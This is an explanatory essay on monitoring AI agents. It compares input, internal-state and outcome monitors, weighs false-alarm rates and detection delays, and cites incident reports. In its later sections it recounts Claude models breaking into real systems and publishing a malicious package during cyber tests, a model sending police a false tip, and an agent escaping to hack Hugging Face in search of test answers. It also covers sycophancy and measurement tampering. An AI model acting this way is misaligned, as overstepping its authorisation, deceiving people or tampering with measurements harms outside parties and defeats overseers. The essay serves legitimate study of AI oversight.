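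The fastest detector, a neural network whose scores went into CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average to raise an alarm, but that average covers only the 24% of cases it caught. The unfounded passages were about 11 tokens long on average, so a typical alarm came around the time the passage ended. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the detectors' average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

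Most of the gap arose because the network's single score kept less than a quarter of the evidence in the 33 measurements. Rescaling the score didn't help. Compared with a simple linear detector, a better score for each token cut the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding up the scores over time cut it by only four or five more.

In the same experiment, Itkin also tested a version that looked for a shift in any direction among 64 of the network's internal values. It caught fewer cases because it needed a higher threshold to keep false alarms down. Monitoring requests has the same problem, since they can change in many ways, while the share of wrong refunds can only go up or down. Monitoring inputs therefore has the largest theoretical advantage when the retailer already has a good idea of which change to look for.

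The promotion would trigger the same alarm after 40 requests even if the agent handled both kinds of order equally well and the error rate never changed.

### When the model has changed and the inputs have not

Suppose instead that the requests stay the same and the company that supplies the agent's language model updates it. For an input monitor, $D$ is now zero because the requests contain no evidence of the change, so more data, a better score or a lower threshold won't help detect it. The monitor will still raise an alarm by chance every 10,000 requests on average.

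Such changes are an ordinary part of running a language model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the model's weights less precisely, and editing its standing instructions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds changes in the tools a model uses, the documents it retrieves and its policy on refusing requests. The retailer's outdated returns policy is another example.

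In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) reproduced this kind of fault with a simulator built from a survey of mental health in technology workplaces. A classifier used 22 survey answers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. The researchers weakened the link between disrupted work and seeking treatment in 20 steps, leaving the mix of answers unchanged. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the three kinds of input monitor tested gave a reliable alarm. One went off often, but its alarms didn't track the size of the change, and chance alone could explain their frequency with 22 answers to compare.

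A monitor that compared predictions with true outcomes detected the fall, but only after the outcomes arrived. With instant outcomes, it first raised an alarm about ten days into the simulation. With a week's delay, the alarm came on day 17. With a delay of a month or a year, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended at about five weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls such a wait a blind period, in which people have to rely on indirect evidence of unknown quality, including error rates estimated without true outcomes.

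A quicker way to notice that a model has changed is to keep sending it the same input. Any lasting change in the response must then come from the model or the software and hardware that run it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 language-model services for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply and found 37 suspected changes. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

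This works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. It also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. But the retailer could use it to learn of an updated model within hours, when the input monitor has nothing to detect and the true outcomes are a month away.

The best place to look for early evidence is therefore just after the point where the fault begins, which may be the request, the model or the returns policy. The data-processing inequality applies again from there, so as long as the later steps stay the same, each can preserve or lose evidence of the fault but cannot add any.

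### Why time left to act matters more

An earlier alarm is valuable only if it allows a better response. Suppose the ledger check raises an alarm one hour after a booking, payment goes out 23 hours later, and a clerk needs ten minutes to correct the sum. An input alarm an hour earlier would save no more money. If the agent paid customers instantly, however, the ledger alarm would come too late to stop the payment.

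Engineers in the process industries start from the total time available. According to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 defines *process safety time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. It is the counterpart of the fault tolerant time interval in cars. A safety system has to respond within this period even under the worst conditions. PTQ (2025), a refining industry magazine, divides the period at the moment a measurement reaches the level that triggers the safety system. The time before that moment corresponds to the detection delay, and the time after it to the time left to act.

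Confusing the whole period with its second part can be dangerous. A technical note from the Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) discusses a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The note counts that time from the trigger point, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. For the refund agent, the whole period is 24 hours. If the ledger check ran 20 hours after booking, only four hours would be left. A ten-hour response would fail the rule when measured against those four hours, but would satisfy it when measured against all 24, even though it would finish six hours after the payment.

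Specialists make this mistake too. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for a related standard, IEC 61511, said that people often use the term wrongly. The committee was adding a new term, maximum equipment response time, because the existing definition was so little help in setting response times.

Maintenance engineers face the same question with machines that wear out slowly. They call the first detectable sign of trouble a *potential failure* and the point where the machine can no longer do its job a *functional failure*. The time between them is the *P–F interval*. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination* requires inspections to be closer together than this interval and to leave enough time to act even when they catch the problem late.

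For example, suppose a bearing starts to vibrate abnormally eight weeks before it fails. If someone inspects it every four weeks, the vibration may go unnoticed for almost four weeks, leaving at least four weeks to replace the bearing. If a new one takes five weeks to arrive, the inspections are too far apart, even though they will always find the fault before the machine stops. Inspecting every two weeks would leave at least six weeks. ReliaMag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* gives half the P–F interval (the time between the first detectable sign and failure, here eight weeks) as the original rule for spacing inspections, and a quarter as an option for more critical equipment.

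Apelgren points out in *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures* that a single kind of failure can also have several P–F intervals. A worn bearing may vibrate abnormally for weeks before it gets hot, so a vibration sensor can give earlier warning than a thermometer. The better choice depends on how long the repair takes. If the engineers have a spare bearing and can fit it within an hour, the thermometer may be good enough.

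The time needed to respond depends on the alarm as well as the repair. Finding out whether an input alarm matters may take up much of the extra warning time, but when a ledger alarm identifies a refund, a clerk can immediately start correcting it.

A large fault can also overwhelm a response that normally works. If the share of wrong refunds jumps to 20%, the agent makes 200 wrong decisions a day, but the clerks can correct only 15. Counting ledger alarms would reveal the jump within about 23 minutes, leaving more than 23 hours before the first affected payment. Correcting one day's mistakes individually would take the clerks about 13 days, so the retailer would have to pause the payments within those hours.

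## How many false alarms does each kind raise?

Pausing all payments makes sense if the agent has started making 200 mistakes a day. If the alarm is false, the retailer has delayed hundreds of correct refunds. How often this happens depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate and on how rare mistakes are.

### Why most alarms are false when mistakes are rare

On a normal day the agent makes ten wrong decisions and 990 right ones. Suppose the input monitor has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the ledger check has rates of 80% and 2%. These are invented figures for two fairly good monitors.

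| | Input monitor | Ledger check |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the 10 wrong decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Alarms on the 990 right decisions | 49.5 | 19.8 |
| All alarms in a day | 56.5 | 27.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 29% |

Bayes' rule gives the last row directly. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

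The share of the input monitor's alarms that point to real mistakes is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.0495), or about 12%. The share is low because there are 99 right decisions for every wrong one, so flagging even 5% of the right decisions produces more false alarms than there are real mistakes.

Improving detection helps less than reducing false alarms. If the input monitor caught every mistake, 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught only 70% of mistakes but its false-alarm rate were halved, 22% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct at that 70% detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

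The same monitor's alarms also become less likely to be correct as the agent improves. If the agent made one mistake a day instead of ten, only 4% of the ledger check's alarms would be correct. If the error rate rose to 20%, 91% would be.

### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a few dozen computers that together write a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves ten records, only 2 in every 100,000 records come from an intrusion.

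Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. It produces about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate is instead one in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. The detection rate affects the share of correct alarms much less. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%.

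Axelsson then compared the required rate with published tests of two approaches. *Anomaly detection* treats unusual behaviour as suspect, while *signature detection* looks for patterns known to accompany attacks. All the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times the required rate. The best signature detector came close to the required rate, but signature detectors did much worse on attacks they had no pattern for. The evidence on anomaly detectors came from a single report, and Axelsson left open whether better anomaly detectors could succeed.

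This compares looking for what is unusual with looking for what is known to be bad. That isn't quite the same as comparing input monitors with consequence monitors, since both approaches can read the same logs.

In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why monitoring inputs for anomalies is so hard. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that unusual but harmless events occur all the time. An anomaly detector can establish that an event is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is malicious. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.

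The base-rate problem persists. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls it a primary driver of alert fatigue and cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

### Why unusual requests are mostly harmless

The refund agent's customers are varied too. A school returns 40 kettles at once, someone writes in verse, and a new product brings questions nobody has asked before. All of these may trigger the input monitor, but most don't make the refund wrong. The ledger check raises far fewer false alarms because a harmless case triggers it only if it looks like a loss.

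The way people set thresholds adds to the difference. If the retailer sets the input monitor to flag the most unusual 1% of normal requests, it will get about ten alarms a day even if the agent never makes a mistake. The ledger check, by contrast, raises no alarms if every sum matches the returned goods.

This advantage depends on how well the monitor measures harm. Suppose the warehouse falls behind, and 10% of correct refunds are booked before anyone scans the parcel. The ledger check then raises 99 false alarms a day, and only 7% of its alarms are correct, which is worse than the input monitor. Conversely, an input rule can be very precise if it detects a condition in which the agent cannot succeed, such as an order record that failed to load.

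### Hospital monitors that look for harm and are usually wrong

Hospital bedside monitors show that consequence monitoring can raise many false alarms. They look for direct signs that a patient is in trouble, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or too little oxygen in the blood. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) studied consecutive patients in intensive care. Drew said in an interview, *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue*, that 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month. The team analysed nearly 13,000 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88% were false.

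Bad measurements only partly explain false alarms. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video from a children's hospital to judge whether 2,445 alarms were valid and actionable. An alarm was valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition. A valid alarm was actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

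| | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General ward | 38.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, most alarms went off because the patient's heart rate or blood pressure really had crossed the limit, but nobody needed to act. Preventing those alarms would require limits that correspond more closely to danger, not a better sensor. Drew and colleagues recommend adjusting the limits to the individual patient.

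Another remedy is to wait before raising the alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting just over 30 seconds would have removed nearly all of these, but nurses would also have learned of every real emergency 30 seconds later.

### An action monitor for a coding agent

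Some monitors of AI agents have much lower false-alarm rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, in which a second model checks actions before the agent carries them out. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. When a slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the monitor then missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, up from 6.6% with the first stage alone.

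Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented base rate), about 17% of this monitor's alarms would be correct.

The rate also depends on which harmless actions the test includes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of the same system by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. The 128 scenarios varied in how clearly the user had authorised an action. The monitor blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, and missed 115 of 142 harmful ones. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's lower rate, because most harmless actions in ordinary work are obviously harmless. They do suggest that the rate will be higher in work where permission is often unclear.

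### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, and a monitor that checks each one has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the probability of at least one false alarm over $n$ independent steps as

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the false-alarm rate for a single step. With a rate of 5% per step, the chance of a false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20.

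The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If each task triggers false alarms at every step or at none, perhaps because of an odd customer name, the rate per task stays at the per-step rate of 5%. At the other extreme, if no task has more than one false alarm, the rate per task over ten steps is 50%. Finding the rate per task therefore requires testing whole tasks, not more individual steps.

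A normal refund takes the agent six steps. If the retailer checked each step with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the steps were independent, it would interrupt about 26% of correct refunds, or 262 a day. To interrupt only 5% of them, the retailer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.85% per step.

The problem affects action monitors as much as probes. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 independent checks has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic reduced the disruption these alarms cause instead of trying to eliminate them. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

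### How many harmless cases it takes to set a threshold

A team that wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% has to choose its threshold using cases known to be harmless. The safest threshold is the highest score among them. But if there are too few cases, even that threshold may be too low to keep the rate within 5%.

Gao uses a standard statistical result to find how many harmless cases are enough. Each harmless case has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance that 59 independent cases all fall outside it is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. With 59 cases, the team can therefore be at least 95% confident that its highest score lies in the top 5%, and that a threshold set there will keep false alarms within the 5% limit. With 58 cases, the confidence is just under 95%. A 10% limit needs 29 cases, and by the same formula a 1% limit needs 299.

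The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same refund count as one. They also have to resemble the cases the monitor will check in use. The retailer has thousands of ordinary refunds, but in the first week of selling gift cards it might not have 59 gift-card refunds that auditors have confirmed as correct. It also can't use harmless cases, however many it has, to estimate how many mistakes the monitor will catch.

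### How a good AUROC can hide a useless alarm

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks unsafe cases above safe ones overall, but an alarm uses only one threshold, usually near the top of the probe's score range.

Suppose a monitor scores 100 safe cases, and six of them score higher than every unsafe case, while the other 94 score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms must be higher than every unsafe case's score, so the monitor catches no unsafe cases.

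Gao found a similar result on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent reads tool output containing planted instructions. The probe had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would obey them. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as caught if the probe raised an alarm on any run in which the agent obeyed them. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run.

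Three other monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting. One read activations at the last token, one used only the visible text, and one combined the two. They caught 20 to 22 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 cases with a safe run, about twice the intended rate. The activation probe raised 14 false alarms. If the cases used to set the threshold had been like those in the test, the chance of 14 or more would have been only 0.17%. The two sets evidently differed, though the agent and the monitor were the same. The text monitor did no better, so the problem wasn't specific to activations.

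Probes did help with two other tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, and predicting, before a small Llama model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The table shows detection rates at the 5% setting.

| What the monitor had to detect | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 38% | 64% |
| Coming refusals | 61% | 72% |
| Agent obeying planted instructions | 5% | 3% |

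For refusals, adding activations also reduced the actual false-alarm rate, from 4.7% to 2.4%. The improvement persisted when Gao removed requests that also appeared in the training data. At the 10% setting, the advantage shrank to about eight percentage points for high-stakes requests and four for refusals.

In a fourth setting, the monitor predicted whether an agent using customer-management software would fail at its task. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few for even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao counts this as a refusal to choose a threshold, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

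The study can't establish how often probes fail in practice. The 38 unsafe AgentDojo cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Both tests on agents used the same seven-billion-parameter model and read only one of its layers, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. Gao also ran each case ten times, unlike a system that tries a task once. When Gao counted only the first run, the text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, and the combined monitor caught two. The results from the two settings where probes helped are also weaker evidence, because earlier results on the same data were already known.

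Gao also tried training a refusal detector for the range of thresholds that an alarm would use. At the 10% setting, it caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms, although its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so the approach is interesting but not yet dependable.

### What too many alarms do to people

If checking an alarm takes the retailer's clerks as long as correcting a refund, they can check only 15 a day. If they checked the input monitor's 57 alarms in random order, they would find about two mistakes among the first 15. With the ledger check's 28 alarms, they would find about four. The monitors have similar detection rates, flagging seven and eight mistakes, but the clerks would catch about twice as many with the ledger check, which raises fewer false alarms.

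Process plants limit alarms for the same reason. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the EEMUA 191 guide allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The page also quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. The basic principles in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), require every alarm to have a definite response, as Google's rule for waking engineers does. They also require that operators have enough time to carry out that response.

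Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion there in 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the things that made the operators' response less effective, along with poor displays and a valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open.

It is harder to show that false alarms themselves slow people down. The children's hospital study compared nurses' response times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. But the study covered only 36 nurses and couldn't adjust for their workload or how ill the patients were.

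A larger follow-up, reported in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), found that needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses responded in 5.5 minutes when a patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, compared with 10.7 minutes when they had not. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. This suggests that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to matter, which is a reasonable use of limited time but dangerous when the judgement is wrong. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

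People who supervise AI agents seem to have similar trouble. Coding agents often ask for permission before each command, and nearly all of those commands are harmless. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with its own monitor. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because their own projects were not at risk.

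If the retailer's clerks became as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, the ledger check would still flag eight mistakes a day, but the clerks would stop only about two mistaken payments a week.

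## Which failures does each kind miss?

A monitor can't catch a failure that leaves no trace in the data it checks, even with few false alarms and attentive clerks. These blind spots depend mostly on which part of the causal chain the monitor covers, so people can predict many of them before anything goes wrong.

| Failure | Input monitor | Internal-state monitor | Consequence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
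| Wrong answer to an ordinary input | Misses it | May catch it if it resembles known mistakes | Catches it if the result can be checked against facts |
| Model or serving fault, inputs unchanged | Misses it | May catch it if it has a baseline from before the fault | Catches it after enough bad results |
| Slow, distant or irreversible harm | May warn in time if the cause is known | May warn in time if the cause is known | Often too late |
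| Harm that no sensor measures | Catches it only by recognising its causes | Catches it only by recognising its causes | Misses it |
| Corrupted outcome measure | Catches it only if the inputs are odd too | May catch it if the model works differently | Misses it, and may report an improvement |
| One fault that blinds both kinds | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |

### Ordinary inputs and permitted actions

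The kettle overpayment belongs in the first row. The request was ordinary, though outside this model's scope, and only the ledger check caught the mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes an automated test on 18 July 2026 that had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips, which the model filled in and submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no such description.

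The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the Anthropic report quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty, so a monitor that enforced those rules would probably have allowed the tip. A check that compared the message with the page, as the ledger check compares a refund with the returned goods, might have stopped it.

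Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, a probe trained to recognise deception might have detected nothing either.

### Faults behind unchanged inputs

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Three separate faults in the systems that run the models had caused the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. An input monitor would have found little, because the trouble began after the requests arrived.

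The complaints were evidence of bad consequences, but they were hard to interpret. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the first reports, in early August, looked much like normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's status page, which dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. The first affected only "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for most of that time. In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of requests to that model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

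A similar fault could easily affect the refund agent. Suppose the company that supplies its model sends 2% of the retailer's requests to a badly configured server, and the agent gets half of those wrong. The overall error rate rises from 1% to about 2%. As with the earlier rise of that size, the retailer would need about 670 decisions to detect it, and would have to wait 30 days for their true outcomes.

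Sending the model the same question every hour is a good way to notice a lasting change, but it works much less well here. Only one question in 50 would reach the bad server, so the retailer would see an affected answer about once every two days and could easily dismiss it as noise. A log of which server handled each request would reveal the fault sooner, but only if someone thought to compare it with where the requests were supposed to go.

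An internal-state monitor can also fail when the model changes. The retailer trained its probe on the old model's activations, so if the supplier replaces the model, the probe may no longer pick out mistakes. It could raise constant false alarms or stop raising alarms at all.

### Harm that comes too late to stop

Some consequences are visible but can't be undone. In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

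Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to reach more of the company's systems.

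An hour is a short detection delay, but stealing credentials takes much less time, so the harm was preventable only before the upload. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that Anthropic has since added at that point, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

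Slow harm is also hard to catch, because its effects appear late and can be blamed on something else. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses two honest customers a day, and each of them buys less from the retailer over the following year. The ledger shows no mismatch, because no money went out. By the time the annual sales figures fall, the agent has turned away about 730 customers, and the retailer may blame a competitor or a weak economy. The signs can take even longer to appear if people keep correcting the fault, as the clerks did with every overpayment until there were too many to fix.

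An early sign may be the only useful evidence in such cases. But somebody has to know already that the sign leads to harm, which is hard to learn when the harm takes a year to appear. The retailer could find out sooner by asking auditors to review a sample of refusals each week, instead of waiting for the effect on sales.

### Harm that nobody measures

Some customers may give up because the agent keeps asking for documents they don't have. The retailer records no decision, so there is no wrong decision to count. The ledger check, the disputes and the audits could all show excellent results even if this happened every day.

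OpenAI had a gap of this kind in its checks in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed OpenAI's checks. The results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also compared the reactions of a small number of users who were given the update before release with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

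The early warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no measure of sycophancy either, but they could notice something they hadn't been asked to look for. This kind of judgement is hard to turn into a threshold, and a team that stopped every release over a vague worry would stop many harmless ones.

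The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout, or longer if counted from when the first users tried the update.

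### When the outcome measure is wrong

The update also shows how a measure can mislead when people use it to train a system. ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added these ratings to the model's reward signals in training. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

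The feedback accurately recorded what users liked, but it was a poor guide to whether the responses were good for them, and training widened the gap between the two. The retailer would have the same problem if it rewarded its agent for reducing customer disputes. An agent that approved every request would have almost no disputes, and the chart would show a large improvement while the retailer lost money.

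*Measurement tampering* is a more direct failure, in which an AI system changes the measurements to show a good result it hasn't achieved. If the refund agent can edit the warehouse's records, it could mark the missing coffee machine as received, and the ledger check would find a match. If the retailer trained the agent to avoid ledger alarms, a false entry would earn the same reward as a correct refund, so the agent could do this without any wish to deceive.

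In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, which presents four collections of text-based cases. Each case has several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. Redwood trained language models to predict the measurements. A detector then had to separate real successes from tampered ones among the cases where every measurement was positive. Redwood's methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the collections but left plenty of room for improvement.

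Adding sensors doesn't solve this problem if the system can tamper with all of them. The detector needs some other evidence about why the measurements look good. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to supply that evidence, with mixed results so far.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent was apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It wasn't altering the scoring system, so this isn't tampering in Redwood's strict sense. But if it had found the answers and nobody had noticed, a monitor that checked only the score would have counted the break-in as a success, even though the high score wouldn't have measured the agent's ability to solve the problem.

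### One fault that blinds both kinds

Combining two monitors helps less if they depend on the same information. Suppose a customer pays 40 pounds for a kettle and 60 for a coffee machine, but a database error lists the price of each as 100 pounds. The customer returns the kettle, and the agent refunds 100 pounds. If both monitors check the refund against that database, both will miss the error.

The input monitor raises no alarm because the request and the record both look normal. The probe detects nothing either, since the agent has reasoned correctly from a false price. The ledger check uses the same record, so it accepts 100 pounds as the right refund for a kettle. The refund also complies with the rule against refunding more than the original payment. The retailer might not discover the error until a customer returns both items and receives 200 pounds for a 100-pound order. Comparing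 the record with the shop's price list would reveal the error immediately.

A false assumption can do the same thing. In the four Claude incidents, Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, which both Anthropic and the partner that built the tests believed. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards it normally ships, as is usual when measuring what a model can do. Leaving them out was safe only if the tests were sealed off. One configuration mistake therefore gave the models access to real targets, gave them a reason to treat those targets as simulated, and undermined the case for running without safeguards.

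The case of the PyPI package is more worrying because the model had evidence that the internet was real. Early in the test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. When Anthropic examined the incidents in September 2026, it showed the network's responses, one at a time, to copies of the model without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

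Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed this one, because the faulty reasoning that led the model to act also misled the monitor. The model's activations gave some evidence that some of its written statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Reading activations as well as text might therefore help, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

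Monitors designed to block actions did better. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers for cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the action monitor from its coding agent would have blocked two. But Anthropic developed the live monitors after discovering the first incidents, so this was not a test on unfamiliar failures. Bot Mutiny reports that the tools Anthropic introduced after the police tip blocked every case Anthropic described, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

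### How long the failures took to notice

The documented cases differ greatly in how the problem came to light.

| Case | What people were watching | What first showed the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | User feedback | Growing complaints | About three weeks until the investigation |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Test results, user approval and testers' impressions | Testers' doubts, then early use | About three days from the start of the rollout |
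| OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face, 2026 | Activity on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own AI models | The agent's activity lasted five days |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Test transcripts, but not thoroughly or in real time | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three, seven for the fourth |
| False police tip, 2026 | Whatever reached the police tip service | A review by Anthropic | 72 days |

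Detection was fastest where many people could see the outputs and had a direct way to complain, and slowest where the affected organisations didn't know an AI system was involved. Those closest to the harm don't always detect it. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations in its first set of incidents, and neither had noticed the activity. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did notice its own intruder.

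Anthropic found the police tip on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October, and that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. If it had reached detectives, there would have been much less than 81 days to act.

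These cases fit the table of blind spots fairly well, but they can't confirm it because none was a controlled comparison in which all three kinds of monitor watched the same failure. For most of them, the conclusion that an input monitor would have missed the problem is inferred from where the fault began.

### What incident records leave out

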